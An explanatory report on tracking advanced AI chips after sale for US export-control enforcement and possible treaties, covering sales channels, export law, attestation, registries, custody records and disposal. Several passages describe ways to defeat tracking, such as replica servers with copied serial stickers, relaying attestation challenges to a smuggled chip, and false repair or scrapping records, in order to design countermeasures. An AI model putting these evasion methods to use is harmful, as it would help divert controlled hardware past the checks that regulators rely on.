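# Tracking AI chips after sale: registries, custody records and location verification

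## Who needs to know where AI chips are, and how the chips are sold

Tracking AI chips after sale means recording which advanced AI processors exist, who holds them and where they are. AI chips need such records because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted their export to China since 2022 and to a longer list of countries since 2023, but a chip bought lawfully in one country can reach another on an ordinary cargo flight. Moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow is called diversion. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, puts the alleged total of diverted or missing chips up to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of almost 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

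One proposed remedy is a registry, a database that links each chip's identity to its owner and declared location. Another is location verification, which means any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. Tracking could eventually also help enforce treaties that limit AI development. The states involved would have to check one another's computing capacity, and chips are the part of that capacity that outsiders might be able to count.

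### From chip to rack

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI. Most of those calculations can run at the same time, so the chip has thousands of small computing cores rather than the few powerful ones in an ordinary processor. The most common kind descends from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia first sold for video games.

Customers seldom handle bare chips. The maker packages the chip with fast memory and mounts it on a module. A server builder fits several modules, often eight, into a server with general-purpose processors, network ports and cooling, and the data centre stacks its servers in racks. The *Business* section of Nvidia's annual filing to investors lists modules, subsystems and rack-scale systems as the usual forms of delivery. Nvidia's Blackwell design joins 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in a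 single liquid-cooled unit, and operators can link hundreds of thousands of GPUs to work as one computer.

Each of these layers can carry its own serial number, and the parts can be separated. A technician who replaces a failed module changes the chip but not the server's serial number. A dishonest dealer could remove all eight modules from a server and sell them, and the empty chassis would still match the invoice. Recording racks takes little work, since one entry covers 72 GPUs in the Blackwell case, but it provides little evidence about any one of them. Labels can also be false, which is why much of the interest has moved to attestation, in which a chip proves its identity cryptographically with a secret key stored in it.

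### The sales channel

Nvidia designs chips and contracts out their manufacture. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names the main contractors: the foundries TSMC and Samsung, which make the silicon wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, which supply memory; and firms such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, which assemble, test and package the finished products. Several companies, most of them in Asia, therefore handle the hardware before Nvidia sells it.

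Chips can be diverted even at the foundry. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, repeats the allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A tracking scheme that started with the designer's sales records would miss all of them. BIS now requires foundries to report quarterly on some of the design firms they serve.

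Large cloud providers, which rent out computing power, and AI developers can buy chips directly from Nvidia. Other customers buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, or buy through the wholesale trade. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), that trade has a few major distributors at the top, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They rarely sell to end customers and instead work through a great many resellers, mostly small, all over the world.

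Nvidia generally knows where its chips go only as far as its first customer. When that customer is a cloud provider, it will hold the chips itself, so Nvidia still knows who has them. When Nvidia sells to a server builder, Nvidia knows who received the modules and the builder knows who ordered the servers. If the servers then pass through a distributor and a reseller to a buyer in a third country, each firm knows its supplier and its customer, but none of them necessarily knows the whole chain.

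In *Segment Information*, a note to its results for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. The figure is plausible because many server builders are headquartered in Taiwan, but it is still an estimate, though from the firm with the best view of the trade. It also describes where companies are based, which may not be where their chips are, since an American company can put its servers in Malaysia.

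Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip's full paper trail is not feasible. They would use documentary checks only to confirm that US companies and their overseas subsidiaries do not themselves sell to prohibited customers. That is a sensible use of auditors' time, but it leaves out resellers, the part of the sales channel the chip designer knows least about.

### What American export law covers

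BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A controlled item here means one that appears on the Commerce Control List under a classification number, and the high-performance AI chips in question fall under 3A090 and 4A090. Whether a sale needs a licence, meaning BIS's permission for that transaction, depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use. Some sales that would otherwise need a licence qualify for a standing exception.

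Since October 2023 Nvidia has needed licences to send its stronger chips to China and to three groups of countries that include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The requirement covers products from single chips such as the H100 to a complete 72-GPU rack. It also applies to buyers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Licences can carry conditions. For example, a February 2026 licence for small numbers of H200 chips to named Chinese customers requires Nvidia to have the chips inspected in the United States before shipment.

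American export law can apply to a chip made in Taiwan and resold in Singapore. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015) explains that the EAR cover goods made in the United States and certain foreign goods that contain enough controlled American content or derive directly from American technology. An item of US origin stays under the rules "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold".

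BIS's current rule, *Reexport*, defines a re-export to include any shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another. *Transfer (in-country)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. The end user is the party that receives the item to use it, not a freight forwarder or dealer who passes it along.

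If a reseller in Singapore ships a server with eight H100s to Shanghai, that is a re-export and needs a licence. If it instead sells the server to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, that is an in-country transfer, which may also need a licence even if the server does not move.

Under the present rules, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they have "knowledge" that it means to divert the chips. BIS requires exporters to inquire when a transaction shows warning signs, which it calls red flags, and forbids them to "self-blind" by arranging not to hear about them. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes the law more strongly in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), as a requirement on exporters to trace end users down the supply chain. It also reports that enforcement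 gaps remain and calls for stricter verification of intermediaries. Both accounts can be true, because an exporter must ask where the goods are going but will usually have broken no rule if it receives a plausible answer and the goods go elsewhere.

The foreign reseller, by contrast, is fully liable, but enforcing the rules against it is difficult. BIS can itself impose civil penalties on a foreign company and cut it off from American exports, but arrests require a Justice Department indictment and then extradition. Inspecting the company's books or warehouse may be impractical without a cooperation agreement with the local government. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require a chip's owner to keep an inventory log, though BIS does require such logs, and reports twice a year, from overseas data centres that it has approved in advance as "validated end users". Those operators comply because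 they want further shipments, an incentive that a reseller that closes after one profitable deal does not have. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

### Five questions about one chip

"Where are the chips?" bundles together several questions, and the evidence that settles one of them may be useless for the next.

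| Question | Evidence that bears on it | An event that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip is this? | Serial number, attestation | A technician swaps a module |
| Who holds it? | Sales records, a registry | The owner sells the server where it stands |
| Where is it? | Inspection, signal timing | Someone ships it |
| Who uses it? | A cloud provider's customer records | A new customer logs in |
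| For what? | Declarations, logs of computing jobs | The same customer starts a different project |

Tracking answers the first three questions. Avellar and Grunewald divide the field slightly differently, into verification of end location, end user and end use. Their "end user" includes both companies that acquire chips and companies that only gain access to them. That grouping is natural in export law, but it is better for designers of tracking systems to separate the holder from the user, because cloud computing lets one company use chips that another holds. As CSIS points out, a chip in Singapore might be running work for an American university or for a Chinese military contractor, and its location would be the same.

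How much this matters depends on the rule that the verifier wants to enforce. A ban on shipping chips to a country concerns location, so the verifier only needs to know whether a chip is still in the country the exporter sent it to. The rule about Chinese parent companies concerns who holds the chips, which measuring distance cannot test. A ban on weapons work concerns how the chips are used. According to Avellar and Grunewald, as of July 2026 the EAR did not directly regulate access through the cloud, although BIS could attach conditions to licences, and a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS wider powers. Under those rules, a company could keep every chip registered, in place and in its own name while renting them all to a customer that could not legally have bought one.

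### Three verifiers and two kinds of error

Three parties have reason to ask these questions, and they do not need the same quality of answer.

Before the goods ship, the exporter, which may be Nvidia, a server builder or a distributor, decides whether to go ahead with the sale. It checks ownership papers, addresses, the size of the order and lists of prohibited parties, and is legally required to be diligent but not certain. Its incentives are mixed because it loses a sale when it refuses a customer but may lose nothing if a diversion goes undetected. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want independent auditors accredited by BIS to share the checking, but no such accreditation system exists yet.

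A licensing state, today chiefly the United States acting through BIS, needs only a lead to open an investigation, but to punish someone it needs evidence that will survive a challenge. Supporters of location verification mostly present it as a source of leads that would tell a small agency where to send its people. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether a violation has occurred, which is close to the standard for punishment. But they also expect investigators to follow up on what the checks find, so their definition fits the whole process better than any single check.

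A treaty partner is worse placed than either. It has no licence to withhold, and the other government may be the one cheating, while controlling customs, company registers and the telephone and data networks that a remote check must pass through. The treaty partner's evidence has to be reliable even if that government has falsified the records. It must also cover the total number of chips, including any in an undeclared cluster, a large group of linked AI chips that the owner has not reported. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a testing ground for such agreements. The mechanisms carry over, but the trust they rely on carries over less well because, as they concede, most of the mechanisms depend to some degree on the honesty of the exporter or the chip's owner.

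Any of the three can go wrong in two ways. A missed diversion is a diverted chip that passes the checks. A false alarm is a warning about a chip whose location and holder are both authorised. False alarms would be common in any scheme that assumed a chip had been diverted whenever it sent no signal. CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centres have no outside connection, so a missing signal does not reliably indicate diversion. Chips stored in a warehouse also send no signal.

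Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, and when diversion is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false warnings than true ones. In a hypothetical registry of a million chips, 10,000 of them diverted, a check that catches 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce 9,000 true warnings and 19,800 false ones, so fewer than a third of the warnings would be correct. A stricter check that catches half the diverted chips and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would be correct in about five of every six warnings, but would miss 5,000 diverted chips.

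Different parties would judge these versions differently. BIS might accept the first if a second, easy check could sort the warnings, but not if each warning required sending an officer abroad. An exporter would object to the first version because most of the customers it flagged would be innocent. Between treaty partners, a false alarm can amount to one government accusing another, and a missed diversion matters mainly when enough chips go missing to build something the treaty forbids. The partners would have to agree in advance on how many missing chips count as a breach.

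## Chip identities and registries

To count missing chips, a verifier must be able to tell one chip from another. The industry identifies chips by a serial number, which the maker prints on the hardware and writes into its sales records, and by a secret key stored inside the chip. An inspector can read the serial number of a chip in a box, but the chip needs power to use its key.

### Serial numbers

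Serial numbers cost almost nothing and already appear in invoices and inventory lists, but anyone with a label printer can copy one. In 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already sent to China. Comparing the stickers with a list would not have revealed such a substitution.

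A fraudster can also use real hardware, by removing the identifier from one chip and attaching it to another. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial numbers for a quick check, then confirming the result by attestation of the powered-on chip, though they concede that attestation takes more time and resources.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation relies on pairs of keys. The private key produces digital signatures, and the matching public key lets anyone check them but not make them. Nvidia built its attestation feature for confidential computing, which protects a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the servers. The customer wants proof that the GPU is genuine before sending any data.

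Nvidia has published few specifications, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the procedure from documents, patents and experiments on the H100. The account below mostly follows their paper, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025).

1. **Key.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses in each H100, which are tiny links that the factory can set only once. It keeps the public key. On the later Blackwell chips, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the private key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer.
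2. **Certificate.** Nvidia signs a certificate that ties the public key to a genuine device. This device identity certificate is one link in a chain of five that leads up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier collects the chain, substitutes its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the driver software, checks every signature and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
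3. **Challenge.** The verifier asks for a report and supplies a random value. For Nvidia's checking service, documented in Nvidia's *Attest GPU V2*, this is a string of 64 hexadecimal characters. Nobody can predict the string, so a recording of an old reply is useless.
4. **Reply.** The chip returns a signed report with 64 records, each containing a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. A hash is a short code that changes if the component changes. The chip signs with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives at start-up and certifies with its permanent one.
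5. **Check.** The verifier checks the signature and the random string, then compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the random string, the hardware model and a unique entity ID among the fields of an attestation result. A registry could store the model and the entity ID. It should file each chip under its permanent device key, because the attestation key depends on measurements the chip takes at startup.

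A successful check shows that a chip holding a particular key was switched on and reachable after the verifier sent the challenge, but not who owns the chip or where it is. Confidential computing also assumes a different opponent from the one a registry would face. Its attacker wants to read or alter a customer's data, and Gu and colleagues note that the threat model excludes attackers who only make the system unavailable and those who open the chip package and probe inside it. A registry's opponent may be the chip's owner, who has the hardware for years and can defeat the check by not answering it. Extracting the key would be a more serious attack, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) names protecting that key as the main security issue for chips that report their own location.

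### Which chips can attest

| Nvidia generation | Identity and security features |
|---|---|
| Volta (V100) | Firmware authentication |
| Turing, Ampere (A100) | Encrypted firmware and firmware revocation; an experimental form of attestation on Ampere |
| Hopper (H100, H200, H20, H800) | Hardware root of trust and attestation |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Attestation, also through Nvidia's fleet-monitoring service |
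| Vera Rubin | Attestation through the same service |

The Ampere version was a proof of concept. In a 2024 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a customer asked which chips supported attestation and was told it was "effectively just Hopper". Blackwell had not yet succeeded Hopper at the time.

Hopper chips would be harder to check against a registry than Nvidia's newer chips. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the attestation procedure for a single chip as identical on Hopper and Blackwell, but Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* quotes an Nvidia official as saying that Blackwell has more security features for attestation and that the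 company is examining options for the older chips. On Hopper, Nvidia documents attestation as part of setting up confidential computing, which requires particular AMD or Intel processors and recent firmware. Although H100s have keys, a data centre full of them may therefore need work on its servers before the chips could respond to a registry.

All of this applies to only one company's hardware. To cover accelerators from AMD, Google or Huawei, a registry would need an equivalent key and certificate from each firm, or would have to rely on serial numbers.

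### Designing an entry

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, sketched a registry in a footnote to *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Each entry would contain a unique identifier such as a serial number, the company that bought the chip, the site or country where the company deployed it, and other relevant data. A working registry would also have to handle repairs, resales and false reports, so a fuller entry might look like this.

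| Field | Who writes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Device key, serial number, model | Chipmaker | When it sets the key |
| Module, server and rack | Server builder, then operator | At assembly and after repairs |
| Holder and its ultimate parent | Seller, with the buyer's confirmation | At each sale |
| Declared site | Holder | At installation and before a move |
| Export authorisation and its conditions | Exporter, checked by the licensing state | Before export |
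| Status: in stock, in transit, installed, stored, scrapped or missing | Holder; the authority can mark a chip missing | At each change |
| Last check: date, method and result | Registry operator | After each check |

The best time to create a chip's registry entry is when the chip receives its key, because that is when it first has an identity that is hard to copy. If the entry were created only at the first sale, chips could vanish from the factory's stock before being recorded. A record made when the key is issued can also identify the factory. Nvidia, for example, has a separate certifying entity for each manufacturing facility, so the certificate chain of one of its network switches leads back to a factory. The chipmaker's entries would still need to be compared with the foundry's output to catch orders like those Huawei allegedly placed through front companies.

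No single party should be able to change a chip's recorded holder. Otherwise, a reseller that had sent servers to Shanghai could falsely record a sale to a university. Requiring the buyer to confirm the sale prevents this, although a shell company set up for the purpose could still confirm a false one. The registry should also keep old values when someone corrects an entry, because an investigator may learn more from seeing that a chip had three owners in a month than from the current owner's name.

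Repairs routinely require changes to the registry. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which found that operators physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, a manageable number to report. The replacement module should arrive with its own entry, and the failed one should keep its entry until somebody repairs or destroys it. If a replacement inherited the failed module's entry, someone could move the old module without the registry showing it. If an operator moves a working module to another server, only the server field changes.

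#### Duplicates and ghosts

Registry software can catch duplicate identities by rejecting a second entry with the same key or serial number and by flagging two companies that both claim to hold one chip. The registry operator can then send each company a cryptographic challenge, which a replica with a copied sticker cannot answer. If both companies answer correctly, someone would still have to check in person, because one company could be forwarding its challenge over the internet to a chip in the other's building.

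A ghost entry is a registry record of a chip that its listed holder no longer has, or that never existed. Ghost entries can arise by accident, when an operator scraps hardware and forgets to report it, or deliberately, when a dealer sells chips but keeps them listed as its own. Regular challenges would expose many of them, and frequent checks are feasible, since Fleet Intelligence already runs its integrity checks daily. But chips that are honestly held can also fail to respond, for example when they are in storage. One workable rule is to let the holder declare a chip stored, and to require other proof, such as an inspection or a recall of the chip, if it does not respond for longer than an agreed period.

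IAPS compares chip tracking with the registers that mobile networks use against phone theft. Every phone sends a unique number, called an IMEI, when it joins a network, and the network refuses any phone whose number is on the blocklist. The comparison is useful mainly for showing that chips lack this automatic check. A phone that cannot join a network is of little use to a thief, so nearly every stolen phone sends its number to one. An AI chip can work for years without contacting anybody outside the building. Checks against a chip registry therefore have to be required by contract, licence condition or law, and the owners a registry most needs to find will be the least likely to report.

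### Who should hold the registry

| | Chipmaker | Government | International or independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Sets the keys and knows its first customers; must ask about later ones | Can compel exporters at home; needs help abroad | Sees what its members or clients agree to show |
| Trust | Has a commercial interest in sales | Credible to its own investigators, less so to rivals | Potentially credible to rivals, if it can check the maker's data |
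| Secrecy | Learns about its customers' fleets | Learns where foreign companies keep their computers | Holds several countries' secrets in one place |

Nvidia already runs part of a registry through Fleet Intelligence, a free service for owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre chips. Customers install a small program that sends data from their servers to Nvidia, and they can then view their inventory by site. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects. Enrolment is voluntary, so smugglers would leave their chips out. As Nvidia describes it, the service also has no field for the export licence, and it shows the inventory to the customer rather than to any authority.

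BIS could make registration a condition of a licence and punish false entries. It can already see American shippers' export filings, which the government keeps from the public for commercial and national-security reasons, and a registry could be kept confidential in the same way. But BIS has limited capacity. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated, and doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough. Companies abroad might also dislike giving an American agency a list of every site where they keep AI chips.

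An international body would be the natural choice for a treaty, but having its own staff would not make it independent of the chipmaker. Nvidia runs the services that check attestation reports, supply the reference values and list the certificates it has revoked. Intel's Trust Authority, a separate verification service, also passes evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia for checking. An inspectorate could verify signatures locally with its own copy of the root certificate, but it might miss recent revocations. It would still have to trust that Nvidia had not issued valid certificates for keys that are not in any chip, or made chips without certifying them. Gu and colleagues could not establish from outside which processor on the H100 produces the attestation report, because Nvidia's patents conflict with one of its presentations.

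For export enforcement, it makes sense for the chipmaker to keep the keys and certificates and for BIS to keep the records of holders and licences, so that neither needs the other's complete file. A treaty would need stronger safeguards, such as inspectors who watch the chipmaker set the keys, because the certificates would come from a company based in one of the member states.

### The published proposals

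IAPS credits the idea of a central chip registry to two 2023 papers, one by Shavit and one by Baker. IAPS is interested in registries because they would make false locations harder to maintain. If a registry lists each chip at a particular place, a buyer who plans to lie about location has to obtain chips registered near where they intend to use them. Faking the location would be much harder for a buyer in South Africa with chips registered in Canada than for a buyer just across a border from the registered site.

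Avellar and Grunewald want a registry for a different reason: BIS could draw chips at random from a central list of serial numbers and owners, then ask the owners to send them in for examination. This recall scheme builds partly on Fist and Grunewald's earlier paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. The registry would ideally cover re-exports from third countries as well as exports from the United States, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every re-exporter and foreign government would cooperate. They also expect the registry to help BIS spot contradictions between companies' reports. Their proposal gives few details on administration and has no rules for disputed entries or for who may amend an entry.

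Scher and Thiergart consider a harder case, in which a state is the one cheating. They propose locating all the chips at one point in time, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then monitoring the chips with cameras or on-chip mechanisms. This is closer to continuous custody than to a register of owners, which suits a setting where a government could falsify ownership papers at will. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason for honest owners to take part, since location checks could let them show cheaply that they still have their chips and are obeying the export rules.

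As of September 2026, BIS had no central list of AI chips and their owners, and no international list existed. BIS had export filings and licence applications, which record cumulative shipments rather than what a site currently holds, and inventory reports from its validated end users. Nvidia had records of customers who voluntarily enrolled.

### One chip's entry

Suppose that a registry did exist, and that Nvidia makes a Blackwell GPU with the serial number 1001. The entry might develop as follows.

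| Event | Change to the entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | New entry: device key, serial number, model; holder Nvidia | Nvidia's certificate |
| Sale to a server builder in Taiwan | Holder becomes the builder; server field reads A | Both companies confirm |
| Export to a cloud company in Vietnam | Holder becomes the cloud company; licence number added; status "in transit" | Both confirm; licence and export filing match |
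| Installation in Hanoi | Site added; status "installed" | Chip 1001 answers a challenge |
| Repair of server A | Server field changes to B | Chip 1001 answers from server B |

Two years later the cloud company wants to sell server B, without moving it, to the Vietnamese subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The site and the chip's responses would stay the same, but the field for the ultimate parent would show that the sale needs a licence. The registry can hold the transfer as pending until BIS grants one.

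A dishonest company could ship chip 1001 to Shenzhen without reporting the sale and put a dead module with a copied sticker in its place. The registry would still list the chip in Hanoi, but the next challenge would go unanswered, and a request to switch the module on would expose the replica. If the buyer in Shenzhen cooperated, however, the company could forward each challenge to him and return the chip's reply. The signature would be valid and the random string correct, so the registry would record chip 1001 as checked that day in Hanoi. Only the extra delay in the reply, or a visit to the rack, could reveal that the chip had moved.

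## Custody records through resale, repair and disposal

A chain of custody is the unbroken record of who held a chip from manufacture to disposal. Several firms write it, so it provides a check separate from the registry. A company can keep its registry entry in order by forwarding the registry's challenges to a chip in Shenzhen, but it still has to account for the chip's shipment there. To falsify the custody record, a dishonest holder has to bring the other firms into the scheme or forge their papers.

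### The papers for one shipment

If an American server builder sold 250 eight-chip servers (2,000 chips) to a data centre in Malaysia, the sale would leave at least six records.

| Document | Who writes it | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | BIS | Permission for a quantity, a buyer and a use | Whether anyone shipped the goods |
| Electronic export filing | Exporter or its freight forwarder | What the exporter declared before departure | Whether the declaration was true |
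| Commercial invoice | Seller | Who bought what, and for how much | Whether the buyer is the end user |
| Air waybill | Carrier or its agent | That the carrier accepted freight for a destination | What the crates contain |
| Warehouse receipt | Receiving warehouse | How many crates arrived, and when | Where they went next |
| Intake log | Data centre | Which serial numbers staff recorded on arrival | Whether the chips are still there |

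The exporter files electronically through the Automated Export System, which issues a transaction number once it accepts the filing. The system lists the item classes, countries and modes of transport permitted for each licence code, and a filing outside those limits produces a "fatal error", according to the Census Bureau's notice *New BIS License Types*. These checks catch careless exporters, but they do not verify that a crate declared as H100 servers contains any.

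Avellar and Grunewald describe a two-step reconciliation of records for a random sample of chips. An auditor would first check whether the parties, quantities and destinations agree across the licence, export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement. The auditor would then compare those documents with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse's receiving reports to check whether the goods moved as declared.

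In the example, the invoice should list 250 servers, the waybill and warehouse receipt 250 crates, and the intake log 2,000 chips, or eight per server. If the log lists only 1,920, ten servers went missing between the warehouse and the racks, and the auditor knows which two firms to question. The auditor should also compare the serial numbers in the log with the seller's packing list, because the totals would still match if someone had swapped ten H100 servers for ten older ones.

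Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of this reading, but they rate the method's effectiveness as low and expect it to work alone only against opponents of low to moderate sophistication. Forged papers and opaque ownership can defeat it. An invoice that matches an intake log is weak evidence if the same people control the seller and the data centre. The carrier's records are better evidence because the carrier has less reason to lie and usually weighs the freight.

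### Liability after resale

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the "knowledge" that makes a seller answerable for a later diversion includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. Avellar and Grunewald give as examples of red flags an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs and a configuration unsuitable for the declared location. Telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use counts as self-blinding.

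BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) expanded the duties when it took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies while BIS collects comments. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, unless the recipient's ultimate parent is based in the United States and the seller files certain reports. A resale between two Singaporean firms that previously needed no application may therefore need one now.

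The rule also covers some cloud access that BIS did not directly regulate in July. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing speed, to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), this control covers later transfers and changes of use, even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. Sellers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about the restriction, so that notice now belongs in the custody file. These sellers must also keep records of how the data centre checks its own customers.

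Two legal commentaries indicate that a seller can no longer rely on a data centre's failure to answer, but they differ slightly on the consequence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that BIS will presume the seller had knowledge, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a red flag that the seller must resolve before proceeding.

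Tracing a chip through several resales remains hard. An auditor who follows a server from a Taiwanese builder to a Singaporean distributor and then a Malaysian reseller needs records from three companies under three legal systems, and may not have a contract with any of them. Certification schemes for sustainable commodities track goods from firm to firm, but companies join them to sell under the label. A chip reseller has no such motive unless its supplier makes certification a condition of sale.

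Diverted shipments can also be small. In September 2026 C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It found Chinese universities and research institutes paying about $30,000 a chip. At that price the average shipment would have held about nine chips, or roughly one server. An auditor who samples at random from a large exporter's sales would seldom pick a shipment that was diverted in this way.

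### Where the record breaks

Even an honest record can fail when responsibility for a chip changes without an ordinary sale, commonly through a lease. If a finance company owns servers that a cloud company runs, a sales ledger will list an owner that has never had the chips on its premises. When the lease ends, the finance company may lease the same servers to someone else. This changes the end user, so it is an in-country transfer under the EAR even though nothing has been sold. The record needs to name both companies and the lease's expiry date.

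When a company becomes insolvent, it loses the person who was supposed to report on its chips. The liquidator who takes over has to raise money for creditors and may know nothing about the conditions on an export licence signed three years earlier. The staff who kept the intake log may have left, and the log may be on a machine that nobody has paid to keep running. Lenders and lessors are better placed to preserve the record because they already want to know where the chips they financed are. A licence could require the holder to give them a copy of the inventory and require a liquidator to notify BIS before selling the chips.

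Repairs create a different weakness. A failed module usually goes back to its maker or a service centre, sometimes across a border, and a different module may return. An owner could hide a missing chip by recording it as "out for repair", because nobody expects to see it in the rack. The service centre, not just the owner, should confirm that it has received that serial number, and the status should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless the centre renews it.

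When a chip is resold, the end-use statement on file still comes from the first customer. A dealer who buys used servers can also split them into modules and sell those separately. Chips can be hard to trace within larger purchases too. C4ADS found that the universities' chips were bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts and supplied through companies without the proper credentials. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) gives the limitation period for export violations as five years. After that, a company has less reason to keep its files, so a chip resold in its sixth year may have no papers from its first sale.

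### Proof of destruction

A chip's custody record should end when the chip is scrapped. A smuggler can therefore benefit from falsely reporting a chip as scrapped, because nobody will ask to inspect it afterwards. Data centres often receive certificates from recyclers when they dispose of equipment, but a certificate for "45 GPU modules" does not establish which modules they were, or whether they were GPUs.

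Better proof would link a particular chip's identity to its destruction. While the module still works, the owner can have it answer a last attestation challenge. A witness independent of the owner then records the serial number and watches the recycler destroy the processor package. Wiping the data leaves the chip intact, and if only the circuit board is broken, a skilled workshop may be able to move the processor to another board. The recycler and the witness then sign a certificate listing the serial numbers, and the registry operator closes each entry.

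Most chips are scrapped because they have failed, and a dead chip may be unable to respond to a challenge. A dishonest owner could put the label from a working H100 on a dead module, scrap the dead module and sell the working one. Sending failed modules back to the maker for examination would make this harder. A cheaper measure is to keep them until the next audit, when an auditor can choose a few for the maker to open. Forty-five modules take up little space.

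### The reports BIS asked of data centres

Until recently, American regulations contained a model for this kind of accounting, the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, which BIS created in 2024. It let approved data centres abroad receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, operators had to send BIS two reports a year listing their current inventory, when each item arrived and who received it (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). They could transfer chips within a country only between their own approved sites.

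In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, replaced these terms with stricter ones. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* required operators to account for all their chips at each site every 1 February and 1 August, including chips not yet installed, and to explain any reductions due to loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. Operators also had to report theft, loss or tampering in transit within 30 days, keep records for five years and adopt disposal procedures that someone else could verify. The guidelines did not specify what would count as verification.

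BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Under that reading, its reporting duties still applied even though BIS was not enforcing them.

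The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight lists the Data Center authorisation among the provisions removed, though BIS's summary does not mention it by name. On the law firm's reading, the log requirement that Avellar and Grunewald hoped BIS would extend to other data centres is gone, and ordinary record-keeping rules do not replace it. BIS could still write the same duties into individual licences, and will have more opportunities to do so now that sales to five more countries need a licence.

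### Balancing one site's books

The categories in the old guidelines are still a sensible basis for an audit. Suppose the Malaysian data centre had 8,000 chips at the start of the year, before the 250 servers arrived.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Counted at the start of the year | 8,000 |
| Received | + 2,000 |
| Out for repair | − 40 |
| Scrapped | − 45 |
| Expected at the end of the year | 9,915 |
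| Counted at the end of the year | 9,700 |
| Unexplained | 215 |

Nuclear inspectors draw up a similar balance for uranium, but they must allow for error in weighing it. Chips can be counted exactly, so a careful count at a site that reports honestly should eventually match its records.

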